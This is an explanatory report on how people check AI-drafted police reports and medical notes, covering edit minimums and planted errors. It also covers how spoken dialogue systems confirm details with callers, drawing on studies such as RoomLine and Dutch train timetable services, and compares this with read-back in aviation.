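An officer can easily meet Draft One's minimum edit requirement without reading the whole draft. A standard draft has 300 to 500 words, and at the 10% setting an officer has to change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Deleted and moved words count, as does text typed into the blanks that Draft One leaves for details missing from the audio. An officer who fills in four blanks with ten words each has met the minimum and may not have read the sentences in between. The software can't detect an error in those sentences, such as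 a mention of a knife that the suspect didn't have.

The minimum-edit requirement is also a nuisance when the draft is good. The family doctors and specialists at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in their AI scribe's notes, so a 10% minimum would have blocked more than half of those notes. Yet about two-thirds of the drafts they rated had no errors they considered potentially harmful. A doctor with a correct draft would have to reword sentences just to meet the minimum, and might introduce a mistake. The problem gets worse as drafts improve, and Axon itself offers to adapt drafts to a department's style so that officers have less to edit.

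### Planted errors

Draft One's other check on reading, which departments can switch on, adds absurd sentences to the draft. The officer can't submit the report or copy the full text until they have removed these sentences. The guide's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a convict sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. The sentences appear only after the officer has accepted the draft from a preview screen, so reading the preview won't reveal them. Removing them doesn't count towards the minimum amount of editing.

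Finding a planted sentence is better evidence that an officer has read the report than a click is, but only for the text up to that sentence. If a 12-sentence report contains one absurd sentence in a random place, an officer who reads from the top and stops on finding it will read an average of six and a half sentences. Planting several sentences would make the officer read further, but an officer can still skim for absurd sentences without considering whether the rest of the report is true.

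Absurd sentences are also the easiest kind of error to catch. In one accidental test, a Draft One-style report in Heber City, Utah, claimed that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A sergeant quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) said this taught the department how important it is to correct AI reports. Dialogue from a crime drama might have produced a much more believable error, which would have been harder to catch.

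Real errors in such documents can look ordinary. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a draft witness statement in which a prototype tool wrote that a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. An officer would have little reason to stop at that sentence, but the description could help identify the wrong person. According to the paper, such additions could weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one.

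Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced police officers prewritten reports with believable errors, including invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists, which describes the exercise, gives no detection rate. It notes that the officers had no training in editing AI text and that the exercise was university research, not police work.

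### Do departments use the safeguards?

It is unclear how many police departments use Axon's setting that plants errors. The company's guide says only that some have switched it on. Axon's chief executive conceded that agencies were giving "not-great feedback" about the feature, according to the American civil liberties organisation ACLU (2024). Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) discusses an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who found that departments had turned off tools that show which reports AI helped to write. Those tools are a different safeguard, but the finding suggests that departments will drop optional protections they find inconvenient.

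EFF found that Axon had told one department about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the steps meant to stop them from submitting unread drafts.

Police departments buy the software to save time, so they have a reason to resist extra steps. According to Techdirt, Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, compared when officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, started and filed their reports, and found that Draft One did not make them faster. If the software saves little time, each forced step makes it harder to justify. Axon's product manager told Police Magazine that the company wants officers to save time but also wants enough "friction points" that they take the steps seriously.

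No published study appears to have measured whether planted sentences or edit minimums make officers catch more real errors. Boulder's police chief told a U.S. Department of Justice newsletter that he had seen no problems since his department adopted Draft One in January 2024. This is weak evidence, because he would not have heard about errors that everyone missed. Boulder also tried monthly audits comparing reports with the video, which could provide better evidence.

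### Realistic planted errors

The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting errors typical of AI and monitoring whether officers correct them. Airport security uses the same method. Software adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Planted errors give the checker feedback, and they make errors less rare, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare things.

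They also provide something that ordinary editing logs lack, a known number of errors to find. That makes it possible to estimate how many real errors remain:

real errors in the drafts ≈ real errors corrected ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose software plants 20 errors across a doctor's notes, and the doctor corrects 12 of them (60%) along with nine real errors. At that rate, the notes probably contained about 15 real errors (9 ÷ 0.6), so about six remain. The estimate is imprecise because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a detection rate from 36% to 81%, which would mean between 11 and 25 real errors.

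The formula works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If all 20 planted errors were obvious, such as mentions of squirrels, and the doctor caught every one, the formula would estimate that there were nine real errors and none remained, when six were still there. A department that relied on such a test would overestimate how well its least careful readers catch real errors.

A realistic planted error might stay in the record. Software that tracks the errors it plants can remove them when the user signs, but this could fail if the user first rewords the sentence so that the software no longer recognises the error, pastes the draft into another program, or reads part of it to a colleague. A doctor who has read a believable false statement might also remember it later as something the patient said.

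Suppose a clinic plants an error in 500 of its 10,000 notes, doctors miss 40% of these errors, and automatic removal fails for 1% of the missed ones. Two false statements would reach patients' records. If 5.3% of the drafts also contain a serious error of their own, as at Davis, that makes 530 drafts, and raising the detection rate by less than half a percentage point would be enough for planting to prevent more errors than it caused. The 1% failure rate is invented, however, and a clinic would have to explain to a harmed patient that it had put the error there deliberately. Planting errors only in practice notes about fictional visits avoids this danger, but people who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual.

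Planted errors could also distract from real ones. Someone who has found the planted sentence may feel the check is complete, as some students in the prescribing experiment may have felt after dealing with a false alert. To test this, researchers would have to compare how many real errors people catch with and without planted ones.

Police departments may soon be able to measure how often officers catch errors in AI-drafted reports without planting errors for them to find. Since December 2025, Axon has offered a setting, off by default, that keeps the AI's original draft. A department that uses it has the recording, the draft and the filed report. Researchers could check the draft against the recording for errors, then count how many remain in the report.

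## Spoken confirmation and repeat prompts

Every spoken confirmation takes up a turn in the conversation, and the user has only a few seconds to catch a wrong word by ear and object, whereas a forced step on a screen can wait while the user reads. Designers of dialogue systems, which let callers book, order or look things up by voice, therefore try to ask for confirmation only when a mistake is likely.

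### Two thresholds and four responses

RoomLine was a telephone system for booking meeting rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, explains that the system usually compared the confidence score for each detail, such as a date, with two thresholds. It accepted the detail without comment if the score was above 0.8, confirmed it implicitly between 0.5 and 0.8, and confirmed it explicitly below 0.5. It also had a cut-off of 0.3, below which it discarded what it had recognised and acted as if it had not understood.

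Suppose an airline's system has the same settings, a caller says "Boston", and the recogniser's best guess is "Austin".

| Confidence in "Austin" | Response | What the caller hears | How the error could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Accept | "What day are you leaving?" | The caller notices "Austin" later, perhaps in the list of flights |
| 0.7 | Confirm implicitly | "Leaving from Austin. On what day?" | The caller objects instead of answering the question |
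| 0.4 | Confirm explicitly | "Did you say Austin?" | The caller says no, and the system recognises the "no" |
| 0.2 | Ask for a repeat | "Sorry, could you say that again?" | The system has already dropped "Austin", but may recognise it again |

Only the last response removes the error without the caller's help, but the same cut-off also discards utterances the system understood correctly. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) report that RoomLine had correctly understood about 40% of the utterances it rejected for low confidence. By their figures, rejecting them was still worthwhile, because a misunderstanding counted 2.24 times as heavily against completing a booking as a failure to understand. Accepting 100 of these utterances would have led to about 60 misunderstandings, which is as bad as 134 failures to understand (60 × 2.24), whereas rejecting them caused 100 failures.

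Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of voice applications, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a call. It recommends confirming related details together. Grouping details saves turns but makes each read-back longer. In the listening test by Hong and colleagues, people found a smaller share of the errors in longer passages, so callers may miss more errors in a summary of six details than in six short questions.

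### What callers do when the guess is wrong

RoomLine's developers recorded 46 people making 449 calls, and Bohus counted how often callers objected when the system repeated a wrong detail. He included both planned forms of confirmation and details the system mentioned only in passing, for example when it said it had found three rooms on Monday and asked which size the caller wanted.

| How the system repeated the detail | Wrong details | Caller did not object at once |
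|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 279 | 29 (10%) |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 118 (52%) |
| Mention in passing | 457 | 319 (70%) |

The form of the question probably explains much of the gap between 10% and 52%, but some of it may come from the details being confirmed, because Bohus did not assign the forms entirely at random. RoomLine chose a response at random a fifth of the time and otherwise used the confidence score, so the errors it confirmed explicitly were mostly ones with low confidence scores. It also never used implicit confirmation for commands such as "help".

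Callers let 118 errors pass after an implicit confirmation, but corrected 49 of them later in the call. All but two of those 49 would have spoiled the booking. Callers never corrected the other 69, but only 14 of those mattered to the task. If RoomLine wrongly recorded that someone wanted a whiteboard, for example, the caller could ignore it and still get a suitable room. The 52% therefore does not mean that half the callers were fooled. Bohus concludes that people correct what they need to correct to reach their goal.

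This looks more like sensibly saving effort than automation bias, although we can't tell from the recordings how many of the harmless errors callers noticed. The same habit is more dangerous when the system keeps the information for someone else. A patient who phones a clinic to book an appointment might leave a wrong medicine uncorrected because the appointment is right, and a doctor might later rely on that entry.

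### Why silence is weak evidence of agreement

Many systems treat a detail as confirmed if the caller doesn't object. How much that should raise the system's confidence depends on how often callers stay silent about wrong details compared with right ones:

odds of an error after no objection = odds before × P(no objection | wrong) ÷ P(no objection | right)

With implicit confirmation, RoomLine's callers raised no objection to 52% of wrong details and to nearly 100% of right ones. A missing objection therefore only about halves the odds of an error. With explicit confirmation, it divides them by about ten. Bohus's counts give these results:

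| How the system repeated the detail | Chance it was wrong beforehand | Chance it was wrong if the caller did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 19% | 2% |
| Implicit confirmation | 29% | 18% |
| Mention in passing | 14% | 11% |

When users did not challenge an implicit confirmation, the detail was still wrong more than one time in six. Yet RoomLine's rule for most unchallenged confirmations was to raise the detail's confidence score to 0.95.

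"No objection" here includes callers who just answered the next question. Complete silence can even be a sign of trouble. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, quote a call to a Dutch train timetable service in which the caller asked to travel on the first day of Christmas. The system asked what time they wanted to travel on 12 July, and the caller said nothing. The system then apologised for not understanding and repeated the question with the same wrong date.

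The question took the date for granted, so the caller could not answer it without accepting 12 July or object without ignoring what the system had asked. In the recordings that Krahmer and colleagues analysed, callers said nothing after 10.3% of implicit confirmations that contained an error and 3.4% of those that didn't. The recordings contained only nine silent replies in total, so these percentages are based on very few calls.

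### How people object

Krahmer and colleagues looked for signals that a system could use to detect its own errors. Twenty people each made six enquiries to two timetable services, and the researchers compared how participants replied to correct and incorrect confirmations.

| Reply | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
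| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |

After an error, people gave longer replies and repeated or corrected details, often without saying "no". A system that detected only the word "no" would have missed more than 40% of objections to explicit questions and most objections to implicit ones. Some replies to explicit questions that contained an error included a "yes", because the caller accepted one part and corrected another, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel".

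The table shows how callers object to errors, not how often they let one pass. Krahmer and colleagues left 44 of 487 exchanges out of these figures, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong detail, by accident or on purpose. The 92.3% is therefore not a detection rate and doesn't contradict Bohus's results.

The system also has to recognise the caller's objection, using the same recogniser that made the error. RoomLine's callers said "no" or something similar in 72% of their replies to explicit confirmation questions that contained a wrong value, but the recogniser's transcripts included such a word in only 61% of those replies. The recogniser sometimes turned short answers into similar-sounding words, such as "small" for "no". An objection such as "I need a different time" contains neither a "no" nor a new value, so a simple rule can miss it even if the recogniser gets every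 word right.

Combining several signals works better. Krahmer and colleagues built a program that used hand-labelled features to detect whether the system had made an error. It was correct in 97% of exchanges, compared with 68% for always guessing that there was no error. If a caller had explicitly accepted an error, though, the researchers counted the exchange as error-free, so the test didn't measure whether the program could detect those errors. They cite later work that reached 90% with information available during a call.

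Bohus trained a model to estimate the chance that a detail was right after the caller's reply:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a*₀ + *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …))

Each *f* is a piece of evidence, such as the original confidence score, a new city in the reply, or how often the recogniser had previously been wrong about that value. Training sets the weights, *a*. After explicit confirmations, the model was wrong about 4.4% of details, compared with 16.5% for RoomLine's simple rules. After implicit confirmations, the error rates were 14.0% for the model and 26.1% for the rules.

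The second result was also better than that of a rule that used a perfect transcript of the caller's reply and assumed the detail was right unless the caller corrected it. That rule misjudged 18.3%, because it accepted any error that the caller let pass. The model could give a value low confidence even when the caller didn't object, for instance because the recogniser often confused that value with another. A system could use such an estimate to decide whether to ask explicitly about a detail that the caller has apparently accepted.

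### What happens after "Please repeat that"

After a repeat prompt, the second attempt often goes worse than the first. Krahmer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Gina-Anne Levow in which the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correctly recognised utterance and 44% after an error.

One reason is that people over-articulate, as they might to someone who is hard of hearing. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied 152 conversations between 39 students and a train information system. Corrections were longer and louder than other utterances, had a higher peak pitch, and followed longer pauses. Speakers did not talk significantly more slowly in corrections overall, but they slowed down as they kept trying to correct the same error. Two of the researchers judged 52% of corrections to be over-articulated,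 compared with 12% of other utterances.

The system misrecognised 70% of the over-articulated corrections and 52% of the others, or about 61% overall (0.52 × 70% + 0.48 × 52%). Even if over-articulation caused the whole difference, persuading everyone to speak normally would have reduced misrecognition only from 61% to 52%. Most of the failures must have had other causes, such as noise on the line, an accent the recogniser handled badly, or a sentence it had no rule for, and these usually persist on the second attempt.

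On average, the system got 43% of the information wrong in a first correction, 57% in a second and 63% in a third. Part of this rise is a selection effect, because the first correction fixes the easy errors and only the difficult ones need a second. Litman and colleagues also note that recognisers were becoming less sensitive to over-articulation by 2005, so the rise may well be smaller in current products.

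Bohus and Rudnicky compared repeat prompts with other ways of recovering. In half of their experiment, RoomLine chose at random among ten responses whenever it failed to understand a caller. The table lists six of these responses.

| Response after a failure to understand | Next utterance correctly understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the situation and what the caller can say | 58.5% |
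| Ask the same question again | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Say nothing | 31.2% |

Asking for a repeat worked only about a third of the time, and was not significantly better than saying nothing. Moving on to a new question worked best, but success there meant that the system understood the new answer, not that it recovered the missing detail. RoomLine could stop asking whether the caller wanted a small or large room and suggest a room instead, but a pharmacy's system can't skip the dose.

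Callers also often don't follow a repeat prompt. Only 31% of those who heard one repeated their words exactly, and many of the rest rephrased. It is unclear whether repeating or rephrasing works better. Bohus and Rudnicky found no significant difference when RoomLine chose its responses at random. Among the train callers, the error rate was 45% for exact repetitions and 72% for paraphrases, perhaps because that system accepted only a limited set of phrases and a paraphrase might not be one of them.

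The cause of the failure probably matters more than the wording of the prompt. In the other half of the RoomLine experiment, a person listened to the calls and chose the system's responses. Here the system understood exact repetitions significantly better than paraphrases. The researchers attributed this to the person asking for a repeat only when it suited the problem. Repeating "Boston" should work if a slamming door drowned it out, but repeating "erase my reservation" will fail, however clearly the caller says it, if the system has no rule for that phrase.

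Extra confirmation questions may be worthwhile if they prevent a series of corrections. The train system that led the conversation and explicitly confirmed every detail took an average of 13.4 turns per task, compared with 11.7 for one that confirmed implicitly and let callers lead more. But callers using the explicit version had to make only 1.3 corrections per task instead of 4.6, and they rated it 31 out of 40, compared with 24. Because the two versions also differed in who led the conversation, confirmation may not account for all of the improvement.

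### Newer voice systems

Most of these figures come from systems with small vocabularies and poor recognition. RoomLine got about a quarter of all words wrong. Current recognisers do far better on clear speech but still make errors in everyday use. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong When Interacting with Proactive Smart Speakers?* (2022) reports frequent errors across 1,213 exchanges in 13 people's homes over three weeks, even when the smart speaker asked simple questions.

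*ScratchThat* (Wu, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) describes software that lets people correct one detail of a voice command without repeating the rest. Someone ordering a pizza from Pizza Hut, for example, can then say "actually make that Papa John's." The software finds the detail to replace by looking for one with a similar meaning and grammatical role. This method was significantly faster than other ways of correcting by voice, but people judged only 77% of the resulting commands accurate, so the corrected command may itself need confirming.

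The method works better for changes of mind than for recognition errors. "Boston" can replace "Austin" because both are cities. But if the recogniser has turned the city into a similar-sounding word that isn't a place, the software may fail to identify which word "Boston" should replace. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Many voice agents in 2025 and 2026 use a large language model to interpret the caller and compose the reply. Such an agent should handle an objection like "I need a different time" better than RoomLine's rules. It may also follow its developers' written instructions on when to confirm, such as always reading back a phone number, instead of using fixed confidence thresholds. Some models take in sound and produce speech directly, and these may not provide the word-by-word confidence scores that developers would need to set a threshold.

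These agents also make it more important to read back the details the system will act on. A language model could say "Boston" aloud and still pass "Austin" to the booking software. The caller would then confirm a correct sentence and receive the wrong ticket. To avoid this, the system can generate the confirmation from the booking data.

### Asking twice

A second confirmation helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed:

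share caught = *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁) × *d*₂

Here *d*₁ is the share of errors that the first check catches, and *d*₂ is the share of the remaining errors that the second catches. If each check catches half the errors independently, together they catch 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). If the second misses every error the first missed, *d*₂ is zero and the total stays at 50%. If it catches a fifth of those errors, the total is 60%.

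One of the Dutch train services confirmed details implicitly during the call, then explicitly confirmed all of them together before searching the timetable. If callers let 52% of errors pass at the implicit check and 10% at the explicit one, as in RoomLine, about 5% would remain after both, provided the checks were independent. If every caller who missed an error in the final summary had also missed it earlier, 10% would remain, and the first check would not have improved the final accuracy.

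A second identical check is unlikely to be independent of the first, because whatever hid the error is usually still there. In Hong and Findlater's listening studies, playing the same read-back twice had no measurable benefit. Users can also become so used to confirming that they say yes to the repeat as automatically as they did the first time.

Software can make a similar mistake by counting the same misrecognition twice. When RoomLine recognised a detail again, it usually multiplied the old probabilities by the new ones and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose it gives "Austin" 0.6 and "Boston" 0.4 each time the caller says "Boston". After the second attempt, its confidence in "Austin" is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. After the fourth it is 84%, high enough to accept without asking. The calculation treats each attempt as new evidence, although the recogniser may be making the same error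 for the same reason. (The probabilities are invented.)

Several designs should make the second check less like the first:

- Rephrasing adds a new clue. A caller who didn't notice "Austin" may notice "So you're flying out of Texas?"
- Spelling separates words that sound similar, since "Boston" and "Austin" differ in three of their six letters. Letter names such as B, D and P are easy to confuse on the phone, so code words such as "Bravo" are safer.
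- An open question, such as "Which city are you leaving from?", can't be answered with an automatic yes. The system can compare the two answers, although they will agree if it misrecognises the city in the same way twice.
- A text message or a keypad avoids the recogniser altogether. Seeing "Austin" on a screen also removes the risk of mishearing it, though not the risk of glancing past it.
- A second person can listen to the recording before seeing the first result.

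These suggestions follow from the causes of the errors, and the dialogue experiments did not measure how much each would help.

### Read-back between people

Pilots and air traffic controllers have long relied on spoken confirmation. A controller tells a pilot to climb to a certain altitude, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for any difference. Hospitals use a similar procedure for telephone orders. The nurse writes the order down and reads it back from the page, and the doctor confirms or corrects it. Because the nurse reads from the page, the doctor checks the written order that the hospital will act on rather than the nurse's memory of it.

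Read-back doesn't catch every error, partly because controllers know what they said and expect to hear it again, much as people who dictate expect to see their own words. Controllers may also be preparing an instruction for another aircraft while the pilot speaks. If the controller says nothing, the pilot may carry on without being able to tell whether the controller checked the read-back or missed an error in it.

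As with transcripts, a low rate of uncorrected errors does not show that controllers listen well, because pilots may simply make few mistakes.

The comparison with voice systems is also limited because a controller checks whether another person has understood an instruction. The pilot knows where the aircraft is and can question an altitude that seems too low before repeating it. In a simple voice system, the prompt "Did you say Austin?" only repeats the recogniser's best guess. Unless the system is programmed to check, that guess could be a city the airline doesn't serve.
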